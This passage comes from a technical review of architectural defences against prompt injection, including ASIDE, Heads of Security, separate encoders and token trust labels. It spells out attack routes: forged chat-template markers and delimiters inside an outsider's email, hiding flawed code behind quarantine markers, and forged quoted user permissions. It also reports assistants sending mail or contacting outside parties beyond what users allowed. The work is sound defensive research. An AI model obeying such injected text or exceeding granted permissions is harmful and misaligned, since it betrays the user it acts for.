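Llama 3.1 8B with ASIDE printed "hacked" in 41.3% of the attacks placed at the end of the data, compared with 43.3% for the delimiter version. The rate was nearly as high even though a probe could perfectly identify the injected instruction as data. The probe shows that the model's internal state contains this information, but how the rest of the model uses it depends on training.

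The mark has some effect. When Zverev and colleagues gave the tokens of an injected instruction their unrotated embeddings and changed nothing else, the model followed the instruction almost twice as often. They also found a direction in the model's states that usually indicates an instruction. In Llama 3.1 8B, 39% of the tokens in injected instructions had states pointing in that direction with delimiters, compared with 15% with ASIDE.

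But a position in U2 or G can still read a rotated token. Suppose, in a toy model, that each key equals the token's embedding and a position in G has the query $(1, 2)$. A token with embedding $(2, 2)$ scores $2 + 4 = 6$ as an instruction. If it is data, the rotation turns it into $(-2, 2)$, which scores 2. The outsider can replace it with a token whose embedding is $(3, -1)$. That token would score 1 as an instruction, but the rotation turns it into $(1, 3)$, which scores 7.

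The outsider can't remove the rotation but can choose words that are effective after it is applied. With a hard mask, the score of every token in W is minus infinity, so the choice of words has no effect. The earlier induction proof fails at its second step for ASIDE and ISE, because a protected position still attends to keys and values that depend on W.

A trained model could also learn to cancel the rotation. Zverev and colleagues tested this by comparing the final position's state in ASIDE and in the delimiter model. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, rose from about 0 to 0.8 by layer 8 and then fell to about 0.7, so training did not fully undo the rotation in this model. With ISE, the similarity passed 0.9 by layer 9. Both results are for particular trained models, and neither architecture forces the later layers to keep the mark.

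### How well the source shows without a mark

Pant and colleagues state a limit on how well anyone can tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at a model's internal representation. If both sources are equally likely, the best possible classifier is wrong with probability

$$P_e = \tfrac12\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}).$$

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, $\tfrac12\sum_z |p(z) - q(z)|$. It is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce each representation equally often, and 1 if no representation comes from both.

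Suppose each source uses only three words:

| Word | Trusted | Untrusted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| please | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| window | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| the | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The differences add up to 0.8, so TV is 0.4 and $P_e$ is 0.3. The best rule is to guess "untrusted" for "window" and "trusted" for the other two words, and it's wrong 30% of the time.

Pant and colleagues measured how much the vocabulary of system prompts from four public collections overlaps with that of 50,000 user messages. With the Llama-3.1 tokeniser, the overlap in token frequencies was 0.517. This overlap equals $1 - \mathrm{TV}$, so $P_e$ is about 26%. Someone who saw a single token from this data without its context would be wrong at least a quarter of the time when guessing whether it came from a system prompt or a user message.

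We can infer little from this limit about a working model, which also has the surrounding text and the chat template's markers. After the first layer, the state at a position can contain information from all the text before it, which may make the source much easier to identify. The theorem then guarantees a positive error only if the two distributions of states still overlap, which Pant and colleagues assume.

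To support this assumption, they measured the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two kinds of text in Llama 3.1 8B. Let $k(a,b)$ be a similarity that is 1 for identical states and approaches 0 for distant ones. Then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(a,a')} + \overline{k(b,b')} - 2\,\overline{k(a,b)},$$

where the bars denote averages, $a$ and $a'$ come from one source, and $b$ and $b'$ come from the other. Two identical distributions have an MMD of 0. The researchers averaged the states over each of 300 texts per source.

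| Layer | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.606 | 0.908 | 0.885 | 0.805 | 0.755 |

They conclude that the model partly separates the two sources in its early-middle layers and later loses some of this separation, and that the distributions overlap at every layer. The measurements don't establish either conclusion.

One problem is that the trusted and untrusted texts differ in subject and style as well as in source. The trusted ones are system prompts, and the untrusted ones are users' messages from a general chat dataset. The 0.606 at layer 0, which Pant and colleagues treat as the raw embeddings, can only reflect different words. The rise to 0.908 could mean that the model represents who wrote the text, or only that it recognises the topic.

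An MMD in this range also doesn't show that two distributions overlap. For example, one source might produce 0 or 2 with equal probability, and another 1 or 3 with equal probability. They never produce the same number, so TV is 1 and a classifier could always tell them apart. But with the similarity $e^{-(a-b)^2/8}$, their MMD is only about 0.35.

A better test would give the model the same texts with different source labels, so any difference in the states could come only from the labels.

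### Does ASIDE escape the theorem?

Pant and colleagues present ASIDE as an early example of the architecture their main theorem calls for, and write that it provides "exactly the non-forgeable, architecture-level separation our result requires". "Non-forgeable" is fair, because no wording in W can remove the rotation if the software labels W correctly. At the first layer, well-chosen embeddings can make TV equal to 1 and $P_e$ equal to 0, as the probe's perfect accuracy suggests.

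But just before this, the paper describes the required separation as a label that survives every layer and that attention cannot modify. ASIDE has no such label, because it rotates the embeddings once and every later layer can change the rotated vectors or mix them with others.

ASIDE removes only the theorem's premise that a model can't reliably tell where text came from. The other two premises still hold. Untrusted text enters the computation that chooses tools, and the model's resistance to unfamiliar wordings depends on a finite set of training examples. The theorem may therefore not apply to ASIDE, but this doesn't provide any guarantee. The 41.3% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B shows that recognising the source of text and controlling its influence are separate problems.

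### When style outweighs the tags

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models infer who is speaking from a text's style as well as from the chat template's tags. On this view, a model may obey an order in W because it sounds like the owner, even though the order is inside a tool message.

They measure this with role probes, whose design Shilov and colleagues describe. Like the probes for ASIDE, these are linear classifiers of a model's internal states. Ye and colleagues took harmless, neutrally written text from a pretraining corpus, placed it inside different role tags and trained the probe to recognise the role. Because the style of the text gives no clue to the role, the probe has to learn the trace that the tags leave in the internal states.

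The researchers then apply the probe to real conversations. If it classifies an injected order inside a tool message as user text, something other than the tag must have produced the user signal, most likely the wording. They call the strength of this signal "Userness". In their tests, injections with higher Userness were more likely to succeed.

This would help explain why a forged chain of thought was the most successful strategy in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. It is also a reason to mark every token, since a tag at the start of a long email may lose influence as more text follows it. But if the model treats the mark as one clue among several, a well-imitated style could still outweigh it.

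Shilov and colleagues trained role probes on GPT-OSS-20B with and without HoS. Without HoS, the probes often assigned harmless tool outputs to the wrong role. With HoS, they did much better across the layers, and the injected instructions in AgentDojo had lower Userness. HoS doesn't change the embeddings, so this effect comes entirely from the attention gates.

It's unclear how much of HoS's resistance to attacks this effect explains. The gates treat tool outputs differently from other text, which may leave a pattern in the states that a probe can detect whether or not the model uses it. The Llama 3.1 8B results for ASIDE show how large the gap can be between a probe's accuracy and a model's behaviour. Researchers could test whether role confusion causes the attacks to succeed by directly changing the Userness of an injected order, without changing its words or the gates, and checking whether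 the model obeys it more or less often.

### Two encoders and one decoder

A model can separate trusted from untrusted text more strongly by processing them in different networks. An encoder is a network that turns an input into vectors, and a decoder is a network that generates the output. In the mailbox example, one encoder could process S, U and U2, and another could process W. The decoder would then generate G using the vectors from both.

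The vectors from the trusted encoder can't depend on W, whatever the weights are, because W never enters that network. The hard mask gives U2 the same property. Separate encoders also don't need a mask in every layer and head. But the second encoder processes W without the owner's question, unless the designer also gives it a copy of the trusted text.

Pant and colleagues exempt separate encoders from their theorem if the two sides interact only through explicitly constrained interfaces. The condition matters because G still has to receive the delivery date from the second encoder, and if the decoder can read that encoder's vectors freely, the order to forward mail may arrive with the date. They name this architecture but do not test it, since all their measurements are on ordinary shared models and tokenisers.

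Goertzel and Yibelo (2025) propose a more detailed version in *PICO*. One channel processes the system prompt, another the user's input, and a gated fusion step combines them. The system prompt's channel stays fixed during training. The design also includes a component specialised in security and a database of known threats. They explain it with mathematics and hypothetical attacks, without experiments on a trained model.

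Under their division, the owner's requests and the outsider's email would both be in the untrusted channel. A mailbox assistant would need either a third channel or a division that puts U and U2 on the trusted side.

### What the fusion step has to withstand

In its common form, gated fusion combines a trusted vector $h_T$ and an untrusted vector $h_U$ as

$$z = g \odot h_T + (1-g) \odot h_U,$$

where each entry of $g$ lies between 0 and 1 and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. If $g$ is exactly 1 everywhere, nothing from W reaches the output, and the assistant can't report the date. With any smaller value, some information from W gets through.

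A gate close to 1 doesn't necessarily make this influence small. For example, if a single entry has $g = 0.9$ and $h_T = 2$, an ordinary email with $h_U = 1$ gives $z = 1.9$. If the outsider can find a text with $h_U = -30$, then $z = 1.8 - 3 = -1.2$, and the sign changes. Normalising $h_U$ before the fusion would limit its size. If $h_U$ were kept between −1 and 1, $z$ would stay between 1.7 and 1.9 as long as $g$ did not change.

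But many gates compute $g$ from both inputs, so the outsider may be able to lower $g$ by changing the email. A gate that depends only on trusted text would prevent this. Even then, later layers could turn a small difference in $z$ into a different choice of tool, as they can with soft gates on attention.

The untrusted encoder has a different weakness. An attacker may find a text whose vectors make the decoder act as it would on a trusted instruction. Training can make this less likely, for example by rewarding the encoder for preserving facts and discarding commands. To rule it out, training would have to work for every text an outsider might send, including texts optimised against that encoder.

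A narrow connection between the encoder and decoder doesn't solve this unless it is very narrow. If the encoder can pass on only 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers, with 16 bits each, it can still send $32 \times 4{,}096 \times 16$, or about 2.1 million bits, which is more than enough for an order. To get the kind of limit that typed answers provide, the designer would have to restrict the encoder's output to a short list of values chosen in advance.

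Models that accept images or recordings provide some evidence that a separate encoder does not, by itself, remove commands from its input. Many of them use one network to turn a picture or sound into vectors, which a language model then reads together with the user's text. These models can follow instructions written in a picture or spoken in a recording. Researchers have also steered the language model's reply by changing images and sounds in ways that people hardly notice.

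The comparison with text is imperfect, because images are easier to optimise. An attacker can adjust the brightness of each pixel slightly but has to choose whole tokens in an email. The designers of these models also built the encoders to pass on as much useful information as possible, rather than to block commands. A text encoder trained to block commands might do better, but its designer would need to test it with adaptive attacks on the encoder and the fusion step together.

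### Separate modules for training data

In *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) built and tested a modular design for a different problem, which was how to train a language model on data that only some users may access. They trained a separate expert module on each restricted dataset, and the system activates only the modules that the current user has permission to use.

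A company could train one module on legal documents and another on sales records. When someone in sales sends a request, the system leaves out the legal module. The legal documents then can't influence the reply, as long as they didn't influence the shared parts of the model or the rule for choosing modules. Like a hard mask, this guarantees confidentiality by construction, but it applies to what the model learned in training.

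Experiments on text and code support the design, which is support that *PICO* lacks, but they don't test prompt injection. The outsider's email arrives after training, as part of the input, and every active module can process it. An assistant that used only the modules its owner was allowed to access could still follow the email's order to forward the owner's mail.

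## How tokens get their labels, and how the labels go wrong

Every design described so far, from the hard mask to separate encoders, depends on software correctly labeling the tokens that came from the outsider. The application has to attach the labels before the model runs and keep them attached while other programs split, store and reassemble the text.

Zhang and colleagues argue that assigning labels takes no judgement about content, because an application already knows whether a passage came from the system prompt, the user, the model or an outside document. They also assume that the attacker cannot control how the application assigns labels. Both assumptions are reasonable for whole messages, but become doubtful when one message contains text by several people, or when a program joins messages and later has to find the boundaries.

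### From message to token

When the mailbox assistant fetches W, the application can record its text with level 20. The chat template then joins S, U, W and U2 into one string, and the application stores the range of characters that W takes up, such as 1,200 to 1,899. The tokeniser returns which characters each token covers, and every token in W's range gets level 20. The model server receives two lists of equal length, one of tokens and one of levels.

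Some systems put the label into the text instead. They write a delimiter before and after W, and a parser alongside the model uses the delimiters to reconstruct the range. Russinovich uses these markers for his veto because they can be passed along with a document from one program to another. But the outsider writes into the same string and can try to write delimiters too.

The chat template's markers have the same weakness. Normally only software inserts these control tokens, but each also has a written form, which many tokenisers convert into the control token wherever it appears, even in the middle of an email. An outsider could write an email containing the marker that ends a tool message, then the marker that opens a user message, and then the order to forward mail.

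If the software assigns labels by searching the finished token list for markers, it ends W too early and gives the order level 80. If it instead uses the original character range, the order stays at level 20. A hard mask then still protects U2, but W still contains what looks like a new request from the owner, and this can affect any position allowed to read W. The software can prevent the forgery by tokenising outside text with marker conversion switched off, so that the written marker becomes a few ordinary tokens.

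Labeling needs particular care in Heads of Security (HoS) because it has a separate channel for template markers. If a program put every control token into that channel, wherever it occurred, it would also put forged markers from W there, and the gates on untrusted text would not apply to them.

### Delimiters that an outsider can write

Suppose the closing delimiter is the word END-EMAIL. The outsider types it after the sentence about 12 May and puts the order below it. The parser ends the span at the typed delimiter, so the order falls outside the span and gets the software's default level.

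Russinovich recommends escaping the delimiters or making them random. To escape them, the software changes any delimiter that occurs in the email before adding its own. This has to happen after all decoding, because a later decoding step could turn an encoded END-EMAIL back into the real delimiter.

A random delimiter is a new string for each request, so the outsider has to guess it. Four hexadecimal characters allow 65,536 possibilities, so an outsider who sends 1,000 emails with one guess each has about a 1.5% chance of guessing correctly at least once. With 32 characters, guessing is practically impossible. The software must not reuse the string, since a reply that quotes the email along with its delimiters would reveal it.

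Random delimiters protect the labels, but they are much less effective if only the model reads them. Zhang and colleagues tested a prompt-based defence that encloses outside text in a random sequence but uses no mask or gate. On Llama-3-8B, it roughly halved the attack success rate on two test sets, from 32.5% to 15.8% and from 24.1% to 12.1%. On a third, the rate rose from 17.2% to 26.6%. A delimiter in the prompt can't guarantee that the model treats the enclosed text differently, whereas a mask applies the parser's labels whatever the model has learned.

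An outsider can also gain by adding a delimiter that lowers trust. Under the veto, the model can't read marked text, so someone who submits code for review could hide a security flaw by wrapping it in the quarantine's delimiters. While studying a backdoor, Russinovich planted one vulnerability in each of 18 files and asked Gemma-3-4B to review them. The model flagged 89% of the files when it could read the marked block and 28% when the veto hid it, compared with 17% of files that had no vulnerability. It raised some of the flags under the veto because the function looked incomplete. Software that uses the veto therefore has to escape opening delimiters as well as closing ones.

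Even with sound delimiters, a token can span the boundary between two parts. If trusted text ends in "pass" and the email begins with "word", the tokeniser may produce the single token "password". Labelling it level 80 would bring some of the outsider's letters into the trusted text, while labelling it level 20 would hide some of the trusted text from U2. Tokenising each part separately and then joining the lists avoids this problem, so the boundary check that Russinovich uses isn't needed.

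### Text by one person inside a message from another

Suppose the owner copies W into the chat window and asks what it means for the building schedule. The software gives the whole message level 80 because it came from the owner. The order to forward mail now has the same level as the question, so a trust mask blocks nothing between them. Level 80 correctly records that the owner submitted the order, but the defence depends on labelling text by its author.

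Shilov and colleagues note that their channels can also mark untrusted spans within a user's message, but some program has to find those spans. The chat window could treat everything the owner pastes as untrusted. That would cover W, but also a to-do list that the owner wrote in another program, which the assistant might then refuse to act on. The window could instead display a question about each paste, which works only if the owner reads it carefully.

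Tools create the same difficulty. The company runs the mail tool itself, so an administrator might decide to trust its output. But different people control the fields that it returns:

| Field | Who controls its content | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Time of arrival | The company's mail server | 80 |
| Folder name | The owner | 80 |
| Sender's display name | The sender | 20 |
| Subject, body and attachment names | The sender | 20 |

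A display name is free text, so it can contain an instruction. Developers have to work out a table like this for every tool and revise it whenever the tool changes. A single mistake can be enough to let an attack through, as Nikolić and colleagues found when they wrongly trusted one element of a web page.

### Labels in storage

An assistant often works from stored text rather than the original message. Search systems usually cut long documents into pieces, store them and retrieve only the relevant ones. Suppose an outsider sends a report with one delimiter at each end, and the system cuts it into six pieces. Only the first and last pieces contain a delimiter. If a search returns one of the other four, it contains nothing the parser can use to identify it as outside text.

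The markers Russinovich uses stay with the text only if the software rewraps each piece or stores its source with it. It is also safer for the parser to give unmarked text the lowest level, so a lost label causes a refusal instead of an attack.

A summary can lose its label even more easily. If the memory tool saves only the text of the assistant's note about the windows, nobody can recover the note's level later, because the text doesn't show who first made the claim.

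The key-value cache can also cause a failure, because serving software usually finds reusable entries by comparing only tokens. Suppose that in one request, W is followed by a second email that reads "Please reply by Friday". That email has level 20 and may read W, so its stored keys and values contain information from W. In another request, W again comes first, but the owner types "Please reply by Friday". Because the tokens are identical, the server may reuse the email's keys and values for the owner's words. The owner's words then carry information from W, even though their label and the mask are both correct. To prevent this, the lookup has to compare labels as well as tokens.

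An operator can extend the hidden-facts test to the whole chain by storing and retrieving the marked document before asking about it. Russinovich proposes a public version in which authors place unique strings in marked text. Any hosted model that reproduces one of these strings isn't applying the veto.

### What a signature proves

CIV, Gupta's trust mask, signs every label together with its token and position. If a faulty program changes the level of a W token from 20 to 80, or moves the token into U2, the check fails. A valid code shows that someone with the key assigned this level to this token at this position, and that none of the three has changed since.

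This helps when labels pass through a database or a machine that another team runs, but does little when they stay inside one program, where an outsider's email can't reach them.

A signature can't show that the label was right. If the owner pastes W into the chat window, the server signs every word of the outsider's order at level 80, and every later check succeeds. The code also doesn't tie the token to one conversation unless the server includes a conversation identifier or uses a new key for each conversation. Otherwise, someone with access to the stored data could copy a signed level-80 token from one conversation to the same position in another.

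Signed email has the same limit. A mail server can check that a message came from the domain it names and that nobody changed it on the way, but an order sent from a supplier's hacked account also passes.

### How the experiments label their text

Researchers who test these defences know exactly where the attacks are, which makes labelling much easier than in a real mailbox. The clearest example is the second round of training for the Provenance-Aware Transformer, where Zhang and colleagues label only the injected orders Ring 3. Ring 3 therefore means "attack" in their training data, but it would mean "came from outside" in their proposed deployment.

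The main test set, with 4,375 examples, comes from the same data and so has the same precise labels. For the other three sets, the main text doesn't state which tokens belong to Ring 3. If only the injected orders do, the 0% attack success rates depend on someone having already found every attack. If all outside text is in Ring 3, the model also needs Ring 3 for its task, for example to read a review whose sentiment it should classify. A model that ignored the review would still score 0%, because an attack counts only if the output matches what the attacker wanted. Zhang and colleagues report no accuracy on the legitimate tasks in these sets, so the results don't show whether the model resists the injected orders or ignores all Ring 3 text.

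In practice, a detector would have to find the orders. Zhang and colleagues also tested one, PromptLocate, which missed none of the injections in two of the four sets, 2% in the third and 8% in the fourth, a set of mathematics problems. If PromptLocate assigned the rings for the fourth set, the 8% it missed would stay in Ring 2, where the bias doesn't apply. With the bias switched off, the finished Llama model followed 67.6% of the injected orders in this set. Multiplying the two rates gives an attack success rate of about 5% instead of 0%. This estimate is rough because the missed orders may not be typical, and an outsider who knew about the detector could write orders it misses more often.

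Using a detector to label tokens also undermines the proof for the hard mask. The proof compares two inputs with the same labels but different untrusted text. A detector chooses labels by reading the text, so the outsider can change the labels by rewording the email, and the proof no longer covers every email they could send.

The labels in HoS are closer to what an application would know. In training, the untrusted channel covers the whole input field, which contains both the material for the task and the injected order, so the model has to learn to use one and ignore the other without help from the label. In the agent tests, Shilov and colleagues mark all tool output as untrusted except in WASP, the web-browsing benchmark, which takes place on a forum and a code-hosting site. There they trust the parts of the interface that users can't change, such as the button for posting a comment, and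 mark posts, issue titles, descriptions and web addresses as untrusted. Labeling pages this way requires knowing how each site builds them, and nobody has done that work for an unfamiliar site. If the attacker runs the site, the buttons are untrustworthy too.

Labels can also go wrong in an evaluation. Shilov and colleagues found that SecAlign's own test on InjecAgent put the tool definitions, the user's task and the record of earlier steps into a single message with the untrusted role. They write that this affects the model's ability to call tools, but the effect seems small in their results. SecAlign gave invalid outputs in 91 of 100 cases with this layout, and in 90 when they moved the whole message to the user role.

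### Too much trust and too little

A labelling program that is right 99% of the time may seem accurate. But an agent that works for an hour can easily read 50 separate passages. If each has an independent 1% chance of a wrong label, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%.$$

To bring this down to 1%, the program could mislabel only about one passage in 5,000.

Some errors aren't dangerous, because they give trusted text too low a level. But assuming that errors are independent understates the risk when someone is looking for them. If the 1% consists of calendar titles that a developer forgot to mark, an outsider can put the order in a calendar invitation, and it will get the wrong label every time.

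The cautious alternative is to label everything external as untrusted, but this suppresses useful documents along with attacks. For uses that need such documents, Zhang and colleagues propose adding more rings and putting some retrieved sources in a trusted one, which requires someone to decide which sources belong there.

The table gives some idea of how much HoS reduces task completion while still letting the model read untrusted text. It shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-OSS-20B completed when there were no attacks. The HoS figures are for the version with the strongest gates.

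| Benchmark | Text marked untrusted | Undefended | HoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | All tool output | 66.3 | 63.2 |
| AgentDyn | All tool output | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| WASP | Only what users can write | 56.2 | 41.6 |

The large loss on AgentDyn, which Llama-3.3-70B also showed, fits the idea that broad labels can block material the agent needs. But the labels on AgentDojo were equally broad and the loss there was small, while GPT-OSS-20B lost almost 15 points on WASP even with finer labels. The kind of task and the strength of the gates evidently matter as well. Isolating the effect of labelling would require running the same benchmark with both broad and fine labels, which Shilov and colleagues don't report doing.

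### When an outsider's instruction is legitimate

Even correct source labels don't determine what an assistant should do. Suppose the owner asks it to install a program by following the steps on the developer's web page, which correctly has level 20 because it comes from outside. It is better to keep the page at level 20 and separately record what the owner permits the assistant to do when following it, such as running commands that change one folder. Raising the page to level 80 would also raise any hidden instruction to upload the owner's passwords.

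*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) bases a broader argument against instruction-data separation on this distinction. It uses contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, under which a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on the sender, the receiver, the person the information concerns, the kind of information, and the condition under which it may pass, such as consent. The paper applies the same five factors to an agent's actions. A channel label identifies only the sender.

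Their main example is an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The approval is a factual claim, not an instruction, so separating instructions from data doesn't help determine whether it is true. A system that stops all external text from affecting decisions will ignore the claim even when it is true.

They turn this into a small theorem. Take two situations in which the agent has exactly the same information. In one the approval is real, and in the other an attacker has invented it. If the agent pays with probability $p$, it must do so in both situations, so

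$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{pays the attacker}} + \underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{refuses the real claim}} = 1.$$

At least one of the two error rates is therefore 50% or more, whatever the agent's design.

The arithmetic is correct, but the theorem applies only where two such situations exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state this condition themselves and add that a trusted check can remove the ambiguity, so their proof doesn't support the "always" in their title. They expect the ambiguity to become more common as agents gain autonomy, but they don't prove that it will.

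The sum also treats both errors alike, though one usually does more harm than the other. Suppose that one approval claim in 100 is false, a fraudulent refund costs €2,000, and delaying a genuine one costs €5. Paying every claim loses €20 per claim on average, while refusing every claim loses about €5. If refunds were €50, paying every claim would lose only €0.50 on average and would be the cheaper policy. A hard mask on the deciding positions amounts to choosing $p$ without regard to the email, which can be sensible for large payments but wasteful for small ones.

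### Which failures a correct label would fix

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also ran several experiments relevant to source labels. In the first, they wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails, where the two emails in a pair differ in one clause. One falsely claims that the assistant already has permission to reply, for example under company policy. The other only mentions that an automated reply would be fine. The user asks the assistant either for a reply or for only a summary. If the user asks for only a summary, the assistant should send nothing. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

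| Model | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, false claim | Reply requested, neutral email | Reply requested, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The false claim added only three or four points. A bigger problem is that both models often sent mail when the user had asked only for a summary. The system prompt may have encouraged this, since it included instructions to send mail directly whenever appropriate, without asking the user first. SecAlign may also overuse tools in general. Shilov and colleagues found that it made tool calls in 30% of another set of email summaries, apparently because the system prompt's instructions about tools encouraged their use.

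In this dataset, the right decision depends only on the user's request, so a model could get every case right even if the tokens that determine its decision couldn't attend to the email. The experiment therefore shows that some models handle permission badly, but it can't test whether keeping external text away from decisions makes an assistant less useful.

Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two Meta classifiers that detect prompt injections, could barely distinguish the two versions, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 where 0.5 is chance. They look for phrases such as "ignore all instructions", which these emails don't contain. A classifier trained on false claims of permission might recognise claims of permission better, but it still couldn't determine from the email alone which ones were true.

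In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the emails over up to 15 rounds, with three separate tries for each of 150 scenarios. The target was an assistant running on the same model, with instructions only to summarise. The original emails had made it send mail in 0.67% of cases, and the rewritten ones succeeded in 96.7%. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it inside the email. The assistant then described the permission as explicitly stated by its user. The best emails also worked on other companies' models, succeeding in 63% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 93% on Gemini 3 Pro.

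A source label would provide the information that the assistant lacked here. The forged quotation arrived inside an outsider's email, so each of its tokens would have level 20, regardless of the name above it. The result suggests that a model is easy to fool when it has to infer the source from a message's layout. It isn't evidence against a system that enforces source labels, because the tested assistants had none.

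Two further experiments support the broader argument better, because the request comes from someone with real authority. In one, a colleague forwards an outside email and makes two requests. The assistant may carry out the first, such as creating a ticket, but not the second, such as confirming an agreement with the vendor. Both requests come from the colleague, so a source label could not separate them. GPT-5.2 contacted the outside party in 65% of the 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that external messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. Ordinary software could enforce that rule completely by checking the recipient's address.

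In the other, the user lets a particular person direct the assistant within certain limits, and that person later asks for something outside them. With no earlier conversation, three models carried out between 30% and 36% of these requests. After up to ten legitimate requests from the same person, the rate fell to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only to about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4. Legitimate requests help a model infer the limits, but an attacker who could shape that history might also lead the model to infer limits that are too broad.

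### Replies to the argument

Shilov and colleagues cite this work and largely accept its point. They write that HoS doesn't determine which sources deserve trust or which instructions the user has authorised, and that strict separation suits only content that the user intends as data. They present HoS as one part of a defence, alongside contextual integrity and an instruction hierarchy. Under an instruction hierarchy, a model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. On this view, the mailbox assistant should use separation when it looks up the delivery date and some other rule when it installs a program.

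*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reaches a similar position without replying to Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian. It says separation is worth pursuing because it could stop a large class of attacks, but warns that hostile data can still do harm through the arguments of a tool call. For example, if the owner asks the assistant to pay the builder and W contains a false account number, the assistant can send the requested payment to the wrong person without following any instruction from the outsider.

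Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose that the model reason about context while a separate system checks claims against reliable records. In the refund example, the software would look for the department head's approval in the expense system and ignore any claim about it in the email. Someone has to build the connection to the expense system, and it covers only refunds. An attacker can switch to a claim that no record covers. The assistant then has to ask its owner or accept one of the two errors.
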